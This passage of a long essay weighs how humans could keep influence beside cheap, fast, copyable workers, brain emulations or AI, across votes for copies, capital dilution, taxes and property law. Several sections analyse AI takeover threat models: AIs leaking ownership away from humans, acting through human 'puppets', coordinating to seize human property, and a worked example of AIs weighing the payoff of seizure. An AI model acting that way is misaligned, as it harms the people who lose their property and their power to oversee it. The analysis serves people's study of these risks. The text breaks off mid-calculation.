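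Contesting a single decision looks more feasible. Suppose a woman wants to stop an em city from diverting her water supply. Human courts would be far too slow, since a 28-day deadline for an appeal would last 77 years for the opposing ems. But an em lawyer could argue the case before an em judge and leave only the important choices to her. If she took an hour to consider a settlement, her opponents would wait six weeks, a normal delay in litigation today. If she slept on it, they would wait nearly a year. Collective protest would work less well, since a march that took a week to organise would begin 19 em years after the decision it opposed.

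People would have to steer the economy through rules that need no further human decisions. For example, revenue from a tax of 1% of output would grow with the economy, while a fixed levy would soon become negligible. But mistakes in these rules would last a long time for ems. If ems found a loophole and a human legislature closed it a week later, they would have used it for 19 subjective years. People would therefore need to get the rules nearly right before they had seen an em economy.

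Humans would have the most power at the start. Caplan argues on Econlib (2016) that they would initially choose which brains to copy and the circumstances in which the copies woke up. Governments could also ban brain emulations (ems), but Hanson argues that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only let another country go first. He adds that computers would improve during the delay, so the eventual change would be more sudden and the first few ems would gain a larger advantage. He would prefer to tax ems and their copies and pay the proceeds to people who lost out. His case against a ban considers only the drawbacks of delay, but a delay would also give legislatures time to write rules while their own procedures still worked.

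### Could ems represent humans?

If humans are too slow, they could appoint ems to act for them. The ideal representative would be a copy of the person it represents, but Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain. At least early on, nobody could have a copy and stay alive in their own body, so most people would have to trust a copy of someone else.

A human could stay in touch with her representative, though awkwardly. If she took ten minutes to answer a question, it would wait about a week for the reply. If she did nothing else during an eight-hour workday, she could give it one instruction per week of its time. It would then make its own decisions for 1.8 years before she returned the next day. Three people working in shifts could close that gap, but they could not discuss anything with it at length.

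The representative would also change. After a calendar month in office, it would have spent 83 years among ems, and its sympathies might lie with them. One remedy would be to store the representative on its first day and start a fresh copy for each decision. Hanson expects ems to make short-lived copies routinely and to regard the end of such a copy as something like forgetting an afternoon. A fresh copy would have its original loyalties but would know nothing of what had happened since. Someone would have to brief it, and whoever did so would gain much of the power the human was trying to keep.

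Humans would also find it hard to check whether a representative is honest. In what Hanson calls a "safe", copies of two ems enter a sealed computer, one shows the other its secret evidence, and only a yes or no comes out. A leader could use this to prove to a citizen that the citizen would agree if she knew everything, but a human citizen could use it only if she had a copy of herself, or of someone she trusted, to send in.

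Humans could also rely on what *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) calls a treaty bot, an AI built to enforce an agreement. The paper suggests that when two sides distrust each other, the less capable side should design the bot and the more capable side should inspect it, because this makes it harder to hide a trick from the less capable side. Humans would be the less capable side here, so they could use this method only if they could build a bot good enough to police ems.

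Some ems might protect human interests out of self-interest. Hanson expects ems to become too inflexible for work after a few subjective centuries and then retire at a slow speed, where running them costs very little. A retired em running at human speed would find the working economy as hard to follow as humans would, and would want many of the same protections. It would probably be a more reliable ally than an em that helped humans only because it was instructed to.

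### Votes for copies

If every copy of an em had a vote, anyone who could afford enough copies could buy an election. A candidate who trailed by 2,000 votes would need 2,001 copies of one loyal supporter to win. Running those copies slowly might cost very little, because Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed. The hardware that runs one em at 1,000 times human speed could instead run a million at a thousandth of human speed, each with its own vote.

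Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. The voting rule would matter a great deal in, for example, a city of 10,000 humans and a million ems, all copied from 100 people whose brains were destroyed during scanning.

| Voting rule | Humans' share of the vote | Main drawback |
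|---|---|---|
| One vote per mind | 1% | Buying copies buys elections |
| Votes in proportion to speed (1,000 for each em) | 0.001% | Buying hardware buys votes |
| Copies share their original's vote | 99% | Each em has one ten-thousandth of a vote |
| Only humans vote | 100% | 99% of the population has no vote |

Hanson thinks that giving each brain emulation (em) one vote would work badly. Weighting votes by speed seems feasible to him, though it would need intrusive monitoring. Weighting would remove the advantage of running many slow copies and give more say to ems who will experience more subjective time under the next government. But because speed costs money, it would also tie political power to spending on hardware, and humans would have almost no political power.

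Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider requiring anyone who creates copies of themselves to share their voting power with those copies. They test such rules by asking whether people would accept them for humans. If humans could duplicate themselves at will, they would surely change their constitutions to stop elections from being decided by who could afford the most duplicates, so it may be fair to treat ems in the same way. Of the options that exclude no one, this one does the most to preserve human influence. However, it disadvantages ems who have long since become different people. One of 10,000 copies would still have only a ten-thousandth of a vote, even if it had lived for 500 years since being copied and disagreed with all the others.

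A commenter on *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong thread about democracy among brain emulations, suggests giving copies the vote only after they have had time to diverge from the original. Another commenter compares this to making children wait 18 years to vote. But an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 18 years in less than a week, so a candidate would only have to order his copies a week earlier.

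The second option is to limit copying. Shulman and Bostrom suggest requiring creators to post a bond that covers a new mind's needs, or handing out permits under a quota. Such limits would violate reproductive freedom if applied to humans. Limits on copying would be hard to enforce without inspecting private computers, though Bostrom and Shulman think a society of digital minds would have to inspect them anyway. A bond would make it more expensive to buy an election by making copies, but a rich enough candidate could still pay it.

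Shulman and Bostrom also ask whether humans could justify giving themselves special privileges. States already favour their own citizens over poorer foreigners, and most people think they owe more to their own communities than to strangers. But an em who worked as a city's administrator would arguably belong to its community more than a human stranger on the other side of the world. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether such discrimination would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. An AI might differ from humans in ways that justified different treatment, but an em would be very similar to a human, so the privileges are hardest to defend in the em economy that Hanson describes.

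The last option is to create a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold human rights and privileges. Humans could then be outnumbered and still be safe. The objection is that the majority's consent would mean little if somebody had designed it in advance, and many people would be troubled by a similar proposal to genetically engineer children's loyalties. Shulman and Bostrom reply that whoever programs a new mind has to give it some preferences, so there may be no neutral default. That reply works better for AI than for ems, because an em starts with the preferences of the person scanned. The closest equivalent for ems would be to scan only people devoted to human welfare, but a rival could scan people devoted to something else.

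A city's choice of rule would also affect its welfare payments. Suppose it had set aside $200 million to pay each of its 10,000 humans a basic income of $20,000. If the ems had an equal claim, the payment would fall to $198 each, which might be enough for an em to live on but not a human. Shulman and Bostrom therefore expect a basic income to require either limits on reproduction or unequal treatment. If every mind had one vote, the ems would decide which.

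### Does the scenario assume too much about ems?

Caplan thinks Hanson only pretends to leave open whether ems are conscious. In his review, he points out that Hanson calls ems the reader's "descendants" and says very little about biological humans. He argues that a truly undecided author would have divided the book evenly between ems and humans. In a later post on Econlib, he estimates that humans get about 2% of the book.

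Hanson replies that nobody could read a book that kept calling its characters "machines that act like humans", and that he makes no philosophical claim by using ordinary words. He also writes that very little happens to biological humans during the em era, so giving them equal space would have made the book very short. In his rejoinder on Econlib (2016), Caplan calls this explanation bizarre, because in Hanson's own scenario humans become enormously rich people of leisure almost overnight. He asks how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would happen to party politics and religion.

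Hanson's point about the short timescale is fair, since people may not change much in a year or two. But Caplan's questions matter more for human influence. People with money, free time and a few months to act might organise intensively or do nothing, and we cannot tell which from a detailed account of em cities.

Caplan also objects to describing humans as marginal when they own most of the assets. He compares them to shareholders in a car company, who don't assemble the cars themselves. Hanson agrees that humans could own most of the em world for a while, but in a comment under Caplan's review he asks how much control stockholders really have over public companies.

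Their deepest disagreement is about what ems would be like. Caplan expects employers to copy the most docile, hard-working people they can find and treat them as slaves. In that case, he argues, at least 90% of Hanson's details are wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, and Caplan judged them 80% wrong. In *Caplan Debate Status*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that he counted only 63% from Caplan's own particulars, half of it because Caplan took ems to be literally robot-like. Hanson adds that because the first scans kill the person scanned, the first people scanned would either expect good treatment for their ems or die against their will.

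If Caplan is right that ems would be docile, humans stay in charge, but most humans may still have little say. Someone who owned a million obedient ems could use them as lobbyists, lawyers and campaign workers, while people without ems could not. If ems are as independent as ordinary people, Caplan expects something much worse, and Hanson does not rule it out. After they debated in October 2016, Caplan reported on Econlib that Hanson saw a 30% chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant to say "at most" 30%.

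### What carries over to AI

Much of this argument applies to any worker that is cheap to copy, whether it is a brain emulation or another kind of AI. Wages fall because the supply of workers can grow until pay barely covers the cost of hardware. AI could push wages down more directly. Hanson's lawyer has to think her copy's life is worth living, whereas pay for an AI system without wants of its own could fall to the cost of running it.

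Speed alone is enough to make human procedures too slow. Bostrom and Shulman argue that if wars and revolutions kept happening at their historical rate but on a digital timescale, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. A society that had one revolution per century by its own clock would have ten in a calendar year at 1,000 times human speed. Fast AI systems would not necessarily rebel at a human rate, so the number depends on their motives. But a human regulator would respond just as late to AI traders as to equally fast ems.

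Other conclusions depend on ems having human minds. Hanson can apply studies of human workers, cities and families to ems because ems would behave like people. He also assumes that nobody could redesign an em's mind much, whereas developers can retrain an AI system to have quite different habits. AI has no equivalent of a representative who shares a person's values because it is a copy of her, or of the hope that ems would feel some gratitude to the humans they came from. However, developers might be able to build an AI system whose only goal was to represent its client faithfully, while any em would have other goals too.

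The voting problem falls between these two groups. Copying makes it possible, but it arises only if the copies have a claim to vote, and that claim is strongest for ems. No country gives AI systems a vote, and legislatures could keep it that way without doing much wrong if the systems turned out to have no interests of their own. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, a critique of Bostrom and Shulman's list, calls some of their proposals too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if they were adapting a declaration of human rights to a world that its categories no longer fit. If AI systems can split, merge and share memories, it may not be clear how many voters there are.

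Hanson expected ems to arrive while AI was less than halfway to human-level ability. In a talk about the book, he said he had asked experienced AI researchers how far their fields had come toward that level in 20 years. They typically answered 5% to 10% of the way, a rate that would put human-level AI two to four centuries away. AI has since improved far faster, while researchers have so far emulated only a simplified fly brain. The first economy with cheap, fast, copyable workers is therefore much more likely to run on AI than on ems, so the parts of Hanson's scenario that depend only on copying and speed deserve to be taken most seriously.

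## Whether owning capital would preserve human control

People whose labour nobody needed could still own the machines that replaced them. Caplan made this point about ems when he compared humans to a car company's shareholders. It applies more easily to AI, since an AI system without wants of its own would presumably not mind having an owner. But even if property rights hold and owners keep their assets and the income from them, an assumption the next section examines, most people own very little, and an owner may have little say in how a company uses its machines.

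### Why machines have raised wages so far

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars or redistribution interrupt it, because the rich save more than the poor and earn better returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel say they think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. They base this on how capital and labour interact in production.

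In a workshop with two carpenters and two hammers, a third hammer adds little because nobody is free to use it, but it would make a third carpenter more valuable. Similarly, when rich people save and build more machines, they push down the return on all machines, including their own, and push up wages. Economists call capital and labour "gross complements" when extra capital lowers its owners' share of income in this way. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

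Now suppose the hammers can swing themselves. The thousandth hammer may be nearly as useful as the first, so owners can keep adding more without lowering the return much. Capital and labour have become "gross substitutes", meaning that more of one no longer makes the other a bottleneck. As machines accumulate, capital's share of income rises towards 100%. Wages need not fall, and Trammell and Patel allow that they might be very high. But wages would be a shrinking part of the economy, and employers could do without the people who earned them.

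### Who would own the machines

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. A town in which three-quarters of the residents own nothing and the rest own equal amounts has a Gini coefficient of 0.75.

That is also Trammell and Patel's figure for wealth in the United States. They originally gave 0.83, and revised it in January 2026 after the report behind it went offline. The figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% of those shares, and the poorest half own 1%. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares at all.

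If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same return, the income Gini coefficient would rise to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher, because the kinds of capital poorer people own would earn lower returns. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, usually their own homes, and an ordinary house in Kansas City can't be used to make robots. The companies that gain most may be start-ups whose shares the public cannot buy. Private firms already account for 19% of US corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Trammell and Patel suggest an income Gini of 0.95 as an illustration. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

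Inequality could then keep growing. Suppose two families each have $1 million and earn 20% a year on it. One saves three-quarters of its income and the other saves half. After fifty years, the first family is about nine times as rich as the second. In today's economy, the first family's saving would also raise other people's wages a little, but under full automation it would not.

Someone who loses their savings today can get a job and start again. If people could no longer earn wages, a person who spent an inheritance could probably never rebuild it, and neither could their children. Poor countries would face a similar problem, since many have caught up with richer ones by importing machines that made their workers more productive.

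### How far labour's share would fall

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income, but objects that a rise from 30% to 70% is very different from a rise to 100%. Labour's share could reach zero only if machines could perfectly replace people in every task, or if capital kept growing relative to labour forever. The second condition requires one more machine to be worth buying however many already exist.

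Fast progress makes this second condition harder to meet. If newer AI chips cause existing ones to lose 30% of their value each year, and savers want a 3% return for waiting, a new chip has to earn at least 33% a year. New chips would have to keep earning that much even after the economy had filled up with chips. Albrecht thinks capital's share could instead settle at 60%, 70% or 80%.

In that case, workers earning 30% of national income would have less leverage than they have now, but a strike could still do damage. Inequality might be severe even then. Trammell and Patel need the extreme case mainly for their claim that a global, progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to contain inequality.

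Albrecht also thinks this tax would hurt workers in the meantime. Suppose savers require a 5% return after tax. With a 50% tax, a factory has to earn 10% before tax to attract investors. A factory that would have earned 7% doesn't get built, and the people who would have worked there earn less. In the standard version of this model, wages eventually fall by more than the tax raises, so workers lose even if the government gives them all the revenue. A worldwide tax would stop capital from moving abroad, but savers could still spend their money instead of investing it.

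The result depends on savers refusing to accept a lower return. It also matters less as people stop living on wages, because they have less wage income to lose. The main drawback would then be slower growth, which Trammell and Patel accept in order to limit inequality.

### Whether humans would stay the owners

Trammell and Patel ask which people would own the capital. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, doubts that people would keep most of it. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Millidge, 2025), he argues that AI systems would gain a growing share even if humans owned all the capital at the start and nobody used force.

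His analogy is the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and dominated politics. Factories, canals and railways needed huge investments, so landowners seemed well placed to profit. Yet they lost their dominance over the next 100 to 200 years, peacefully in many countries.

Millidge's explanation is partly about information. A landlord who knew what a field would yield could set the rent so high that the tenant farmer kept almost nothing. But landlords had no idea what a cotton mill on the same field could earn. If a mill owner would have paid £500 and the landlord asked for only £100, the owner kept the other £400 and invested it in his next mill. Millidge expects human investors to be at the same disadvantage with AI systems that understand new industries better than they do.

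Index funds, which hold shares in many companies, would not give people a stake in everything. They mostly hold established companies, while much of the growth during an economic revolution comes from new ones.

However, mill owners could legally keep what they earned, whereas no country currently lets an AI system own property in its own name. Wider voting rights, inheritance taxes and land reform also contributed to the aristocracy's decline, so the decline does not measure how much landowners would have lost through investment alone. Many aristocratic families also stayed rich, so the analogy is better evidence that capital owners could lose dominance than that they would become poor.

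### The arithmetic of dilution

Millidge adds that even a small leak would be enough. If human owners lose a fixed fraction of their share to AIs in each round of growth, then after *n* rounds they have

human share = (1 − leak)ⁿ.

Half is gone after 69 rounds if the leak is 1% per round, and after 7 rounds if it is 10%. A round is roughly the time it takes one generation of businesses to replace another. If that is twenty years, losing half takes 1,380 years at the lower rate and 140 at the higher. If AI shortens a round to one year, it takes 69 years or 7.

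The calculation assumes that nothing flows back, but humans could tax AI-owned assets or sell AIs land and energy. If humans also gain a fixed fraction of what AIs own in each round, their share no longer falls to zero. It settles at

return flow / (leak + return flow).

| Humans lose, per round | AIs lose, per round | Humans down to half | Human share settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of their holdings | Nothing | After 69 rounds | 0% |
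| 10% | Nothing | After 7 rounds | 0% |
| 10% | 2% of their holdings | After 8 rounds | 17% |
| 1% | 2% | Never | 67% |

A modest flow of wealth from AIs back to humans would barely delay a fast decline in humans' share of wealth, but would eventually stop it. Millidge's conclusion that this share shrinks towards zero therefore holds only if governments cannot or will not tax what AIs own.

It also depends on AIs being able to own things. If the law forbids that, the 1% goes to the people who own successful AI companies, which makes some humans richer than others but leaves humanity's share at 100%. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, list several ways around such a law. Governments might grant AIs legal personhood, companies might authorise them to make agreements, or AIs might act through human "puppets". A law against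 AI ownership could therefore keep humanity's official share at 100% while AI systems decided how to use the assets.

Millidge sees little commercial reason to build AIs that work for themselves, since businesses usually want software that follows instructions. He expects such AIs to arise from mistakes, malice or a gradual increase in autonomy, and he wants regulation to prevent AI populations that can copy and support themselves. If the regulation worked, and human investors had loyal and equally capable AI advisers, much of the information gap behind the leak would disappear.

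### Owning a company without controlling it

People who keep all their capital may still have little control over the companies they own. Suppose a nurse has $500 of her pension in a company worth $1 trillion. If she spent a weekend working out how to make the company 1% more valuable, and persuaded its managers to do it, shareholders would gain $10 billion in total, of which her share would be $5. She and millions of shareholders like her have little financial reason to try. She probably cannot vote her shares either, because the pension fund's managers vote them for her.

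Some shares carry no votes, and others carry extra ones. If a founder keeps 10% of a company's shares with ten votes each, and the public owns the other 90% with one vote each, the founder has 53% of the votes and can outvote all the other shareholders combined.

Managers also know far more about a company than its shareholders do. Millidge thinks owners can usually do little more than prevent the worst abuses, and that AI managers would widen the gap because they would work faster and could coordinate with one another more easily. A shareholder who disliked what a company did could still sell, but that would help only if other companies behaved differently. Owners could also hire AI auditors, if they had a way to tell whether the auditors were honest.

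Large owners are better able to control a company. Someone with 30% of the shares can often replace the chief executive and has good reason to watch what the managers do. But if control requires stakes that large, a few rich people could keep control of the economy while everyone else lost it.

### Five ways to share the capital

Governments could spread ownership more widely, or spread only the income from it. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare the main proposals by how much control each gives citizens. Their order runs from least control to most:

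| Scheme | Where citizens' income comes from | What citizens control |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of machines | Nothing |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments from the state to everyone | Their votes, which affect how the state taxes and regulates companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Returns on a state-owned investment fund, paid out or spent on services | Their votes, which also affect what the state does as a shareholder |
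| Universal basic capital | Income-earning assets that each citizen owns | The votes attached to their shares, if there are any |
| Basic capital with kill switches | The same | Also a device to direct, stop or destroy particular equipment |

A fund or a personal shareholding has an advantage over basic income if a company moves abroad. The government may no longer be able to tax the company, but shareholders still receive dividends and can still vote.

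Trammell and Ho say that any sovereign wealth fund gives citizens more control than basic income does. That seems too strong, because the extra power goes to the government, and a government that ignored its citizens could also ignore them when acting as a shareholder. In their conclusion, they say more carefully that such funds give more control to the citizenry "or at least the state".

They also point out that a democratically run fund could give people more control than basic capital in some ways. If every citizen had a few voting shares, each would have as little reason to vote them as the nurse does. A fund could hire analysts and cast all the votes together.

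Workers can stop production today by going on strike, and the kill switch is meant to let citizens stop it by turning off their machines. Trammell and Ho use this idea to illustrate tangible control, and warn that a badly designed version would be extremely dangerous. One angry owner might cut the power to a hospital, or a hacker might cut it everywhere. Companies would also have a reason to build new machines without switches, so the switches would become less effective unless the law covered new equipment as well.

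Trammell and Patel similarly argue that people can have power because they can destroy things, even when nobody needs their work. They give engineered viruses as an example, though they hope for something much less destructive. A reader commented on their essay that viruses threaten people more than they threaten a state run by machines, and that such a state would come to see a free population as a danger. A switch that only stops machines avoids the first problem but perhaps not the second.

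### Letting people buy control for themselves

Even if people need some control over capital, the state may not have to give it to them. It could pay everyone cash and let them choose how to use it. Trammell and Ho compare this to the debate about whether to give poor people money or food stamps. Some recipients might buy bonds or non-voting shares. Others might pay slightly more for voting shares, or buy a family farm to run themselves. People who trusted the state to keep paying could spend everything.

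This would respect people's choices, but Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might go wrong. People used to living on wages might save too little or invest badly. Large investors can often get better returns than small ones, so a public fund might manage everyone's money more cheaply. And if many people sold their control, those who kept theirs could suffer too, because a few owners could gain enough power to dominate politics.

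The last reason seems the strongest. The nurse would lose almost nothing by swapping her voting shares for slightly cheaper non-voting ones, and neither would anyone else, but if everyone did it, the founder would control the company alone. Democracies forbid people to sell their votes in elections for much the same reason. Ownership can also become concentrated, as it did when Russia privatised state companies in the 1990s. The government gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares, but many people sold them cheaply, and a small group of businessmen gained control of major companies.

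Growiec and colleagues want basic capital to be non-transferable, since inequality would return if people could sell or accumulate it. This restriction would protect citizens' joint control by limiting what each of them could do with their own property. For example, a family could not sell its basic capital to pay for an operation or start a business.

### Finding the money

Every scheme except philanthropy needs the state to obtain money or assets. Income taxes will raise less if people earn less. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2025) suggests that consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue at first, since people would still be buying things. These taxes would stop working if AI systems used a growing share of resources for their own purposes. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems.

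Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing a growing AI economy as a harvesting problem. If a government takes too much now, it will have less to tax later, just as overfishing leaves fewer fish to catch. The best tax rate depends on how much people care about the future compared with the present. In the calculation of how human ownership is diluted, such a tax would count as wealth flowing back to humans.

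Another option is to tax capital and pay out the proceeds as basic income. In Growiec and colleagues' model, this can reduce income inequality as much as basic capital does, but a small group still owns the capital. Growiec and colleagues expect those owners to hide assets, move them abroad and lobby for the payments to grow more slowly than profits. With basic capital, payments grow automatically with the capital stock, so citizens don't have to campaign every year for them to keep up.

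Capital flight would also become easier. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and she puts all her new investment in the other. Trammell and Patel estimate that the low-tax country would have twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after around a decade at a 5% return, or after less than a year at a 100% return. Voters could still choose a high tax, but they would have little time to benefit from it. Land cannot move, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, which limits what a tax on them could raise.

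*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing the use of AI. Tokens are the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies often charge by the token. If a customer spent $1 on tokens, a 10% tax would give 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer used the AI. Even countries without AI companies or data centres would get revenue. Irwin and colleagues want governments to act while they still have an incentive to look after citizens.

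Growiec and colleagues find that a token tax is the least effective option in the long run. They expect AI software to become so abundant that its share of income will shrink toward zero, while most income goes to the owners of chips and robots. The two papers partly disagree because Irwin and colleagues consider only the period when humans still do most of the consuming. Their version of the tax also exempts sales between businesses to avoid discouraging investment, so a company that replaced its accountants with AI might pay nothing.

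*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) points to a different source of tax revenue, the markup that an AI company can charge above its costs. In the simulation, competition eventually removes other profits, so taxes on robots or corporate profits collect little of the value that AI creates. The markup is 25% of the value added in the sector where AI does cognitive work, a figure meant as an illustration rather than an estimate. If AI companies compete until they charge little more than their costs, a tax on markups will also collect little.

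A tax can also raise money without giving firms any reason to keep their workers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows this for a proportional tax on profits. If replacing workers raises a firm's profit from $100 to $110, a 50% tax leaves the firm with $55 if it replaces them and $50 if it doesn't, so it still replaces them. A $12 tax on the automation itself would leave only $98, so the firm would keep its workers. Taxes on capital have a larger effect in Albrecht's model because it covers how much people save, while Falk and Tsoukalas model what firms do with the opportunities they have.

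A tax on automation would thus protect workers' leverage as well as raise revenue, at least while the work still needed doing. But *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reviews this literature, notes that some scholars think such taxes are hard to define and administer. A spreadsheet, for example, replaces clerks but also makes accountants more productive, so it is unclear whether it would count as automation. In the model in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), by Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, taxing AI becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs begin to consider switching to manual ones.

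### Whether a shrinking share matters

Humans can grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks, if the economy grows fast enough. Suppose the economy doubles in each round while humans lose 10% of their remaining share. After seven rounds, humans own 48% of an economy 128 times as large, which makes them about 61 times as rich as before. Millidge thinks it plausible that almost everyone would live far better than today while humanity's share shrank towards zero. He notes that a minor rich person today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several centuries ago. Someone who cares mainly about health, comfort and free time might gladly accept this, and someone who thinks sophisticated AIs would deserve a share of their own might even prefer it.

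The calculation is about humanity as a whole, though. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so multiplying their wealth by sixty-one would not help them. They would gain only if others shared the proceeds with them.

A falling share of wealth could also hurt people who own assets, because AIs could outbid them for land. If humans held 1% of all wealth and spent the same fraction of it on land as AIs did, they would end up with about 1% of the land, even if they were far richer than they are today.

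Growiec and colleagues think that competition for land, energy and minerals might also lead to conflict, in which sufficiently capable AIs could decide to ignore human property rights. Humans with a small share of the world's wealth would have few means of stopping them, even if they had lived comfortably until then.

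## Whether contracts and property rights would still be enforced

Even a small share of a vast economy could keep people comfortable, as long as somebody stopped others from taking it. Courts do that today, backed by police and bailiffs. Courts also decide how the law applies to contracts made by machines, and so far they have generally treated the machine as a tool of whoever uses it.

### Deals that software makes today

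Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Under section 14, two computer programs can form a contract between the people who use them, even if nobody looked at the terms. Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to buy her a printer, and it orders one for $300 from a shop whose software accepts the order. She owes the shop $300 and the shop owes her a printer, although no human knew about the sale when it happened.

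The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024, which has no legal force until a country enacts it. It also attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, but it protects that person from some unexpected actions. For example, the shop could not hold the woman to a price of $30,000 for the printer if she could not reasonably have expected her agent to agree to it and the shop should have realised this. She would probably have to pay if the price were $400. The older American statute lets people undo some of their own mistakes, such as typing 100 instead of 10, but it does not clearly cover a mistake by their agent.

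Companies can also be held liable for what their software tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a discount for bereaved travellers after his flight. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The tribunal based its decision on careless misinformation rather than breach of contract, and other courts don't have to follow it.

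A user's permission may not be enough for an AI agent to act on a website, because the website's owner may object. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a shopping agent that, Amazon claimed, entered customers' accounts without Amazon's consent. If a shop can refuse its customers' agents, people can delegate their shopping there only on the shop's terms.

Under all these rules, a customer who loses money has a person or company to sue. The rules work because a person or company uses or owns the software and a court can make them pay. Neither condition is certain in an economy where machines do most of the work and own or control much of the wealth.

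### Would AIs protect human property to protect their own?

*Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009) argues that people should care less about what future robots want than about whether those robots obey a law that humans can also accept. Hanson's "robots" include AIs of every kind. He compares the choice to picking a country to retire to. A sensible retiree would look for low prices, people she liked and protection from thieves. She would not study the locals' answers to a values survey, and she would gain nothing by choosing a country whose people were weak or stupid.

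In Hanson's account, humans and robots would at first be useful trading partners for each other. Later, when robots were vastly more capable, humans would have few skills to sell and would live on what they owned, like retirees. They could still prosper if robots used the same law to keep the peace with humans as they used among themselves. Hanson made a similar case for ems in *The Age of Em*. In a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson hopes that ems would be reluctant to rob or kill humans if both groups relied on closely connected legal, financial and political systems, and if many ems still had social ties to humans.

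Suppose a retired man owns a bungalow, and the land registry and courts that protect his title also protect the sites of a thousand AI-run companies. If a court let one of those companies take the bungalow simply because its owner was weak, the smaller companies would have reason to worry about their own sites, so they might defend his title to protect theirs.

This argument depends on there being many AIs, none of them powerful enough to do without courts. A commenter under Hanson's post objects that people mainly fear a single unaccountable power, and that a shared law would have to include some way to prevent one. The comparison with retirees is also imperfect. Workers who robbed today's pensioners would endanger their own pensions, and many of them have parents who live on one. Hanson's ems would eventually retire too, but an AI system might never expect to.

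Sharing a legal system with AIs would also protect people only against theft. Someone who wanted their property might be able to get the law changed instead. If AI companies persuaded a legislature to tax "underused" land at 5% of its value each year, an owner who had to sell land to pay the tax would lose half of it in about 14 years. Courts would enforce the tax, and AIs' own property rights would be as secure as before.

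The same problem limits the proposal in *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and colleagues, 2025) to design AI agents that obey human laws. Such an agent would not steal the bungalow, but it would presumably help collect the tax. Another commenter under Hanson's post asks why engineers who could make robots value obeying the law would not also give them other good values. One answer is that people disagree about values and already have a written body of law, but relying on that law makes it more important who writes it.

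### The case that they would not

Caplan objects that a small risk becomes a large one if it recurs often enough. He calculates that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance over a calendar year would be around 40%, because ems would live through millennia in that time. His figure implies about 100 generations a year. If ems ran at 1,000 times human speed, each generation would last only ten em years. With thirty-year generations, the risk falls to about 15% a year, which is still far too high for retirement planning.

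Hanson replied that Caplan thought he was offering more reassurance than he could give. He had called this outcome "a reasonable hope", and he said he could say little about what might happen to humans after the year or two of the em era.

In *Dos Capital*, a response to Trammell and Patel's essay on inequality, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that they assume, without saying so, that governments and AIs will respect private property forever and on any scale. He thinks AIs might coordinate to take what humans own while continuing to respect each other's property. In his view, groups with a lot of wealth but little power have often had their property taken this way.

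Medieval history offers some support for the view that one group can lose its property without others losing confidence in theirs. Edward I expelled the Jews from England in 1290, and the Crown took their houses and the debts owed to them. English landowners did not conclude that their own titles were worthless, because everyone could see who was at risk. Humans and AIs would be just as easy to tell apart.

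That suggests Hanson's hope would be more realistic if human and AI property were mixed until nobody could separate them cheaply. If human pension funds held shares in most AI-run companies, and those companies had borrowed against human-owned land, cancelling human claims would leave many of the companies with bad debts. Separate registries or currencies for AIs would make the two kinds of property easier to separate.

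Mowshowitz quotes several others who share his doubts. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares relying on legal title against a superintelligence to waving an "I OWN YOU" card at the sea. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, who responded to Trammell and Patel in January 2026, finds it odd to imagine AI with such fantastic abilities still under human control and subject to the property law of 2025. He considers a loss of control more realistic. But if the world did become so abundant, he would expect people's own understanding of property to change considerably. Humans might then change one another's property claims even if no AI rebelled.

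### A worked example

A simple calculation shows where these disagreements lie. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a group of AIs could seize human property and gain 80, once. If they respect it, they can go on trading with humans and gain 10 in every later period. They also care somewhat less about later gains, and count each period at 0.9 times the value of the one before. Future trade is then worth

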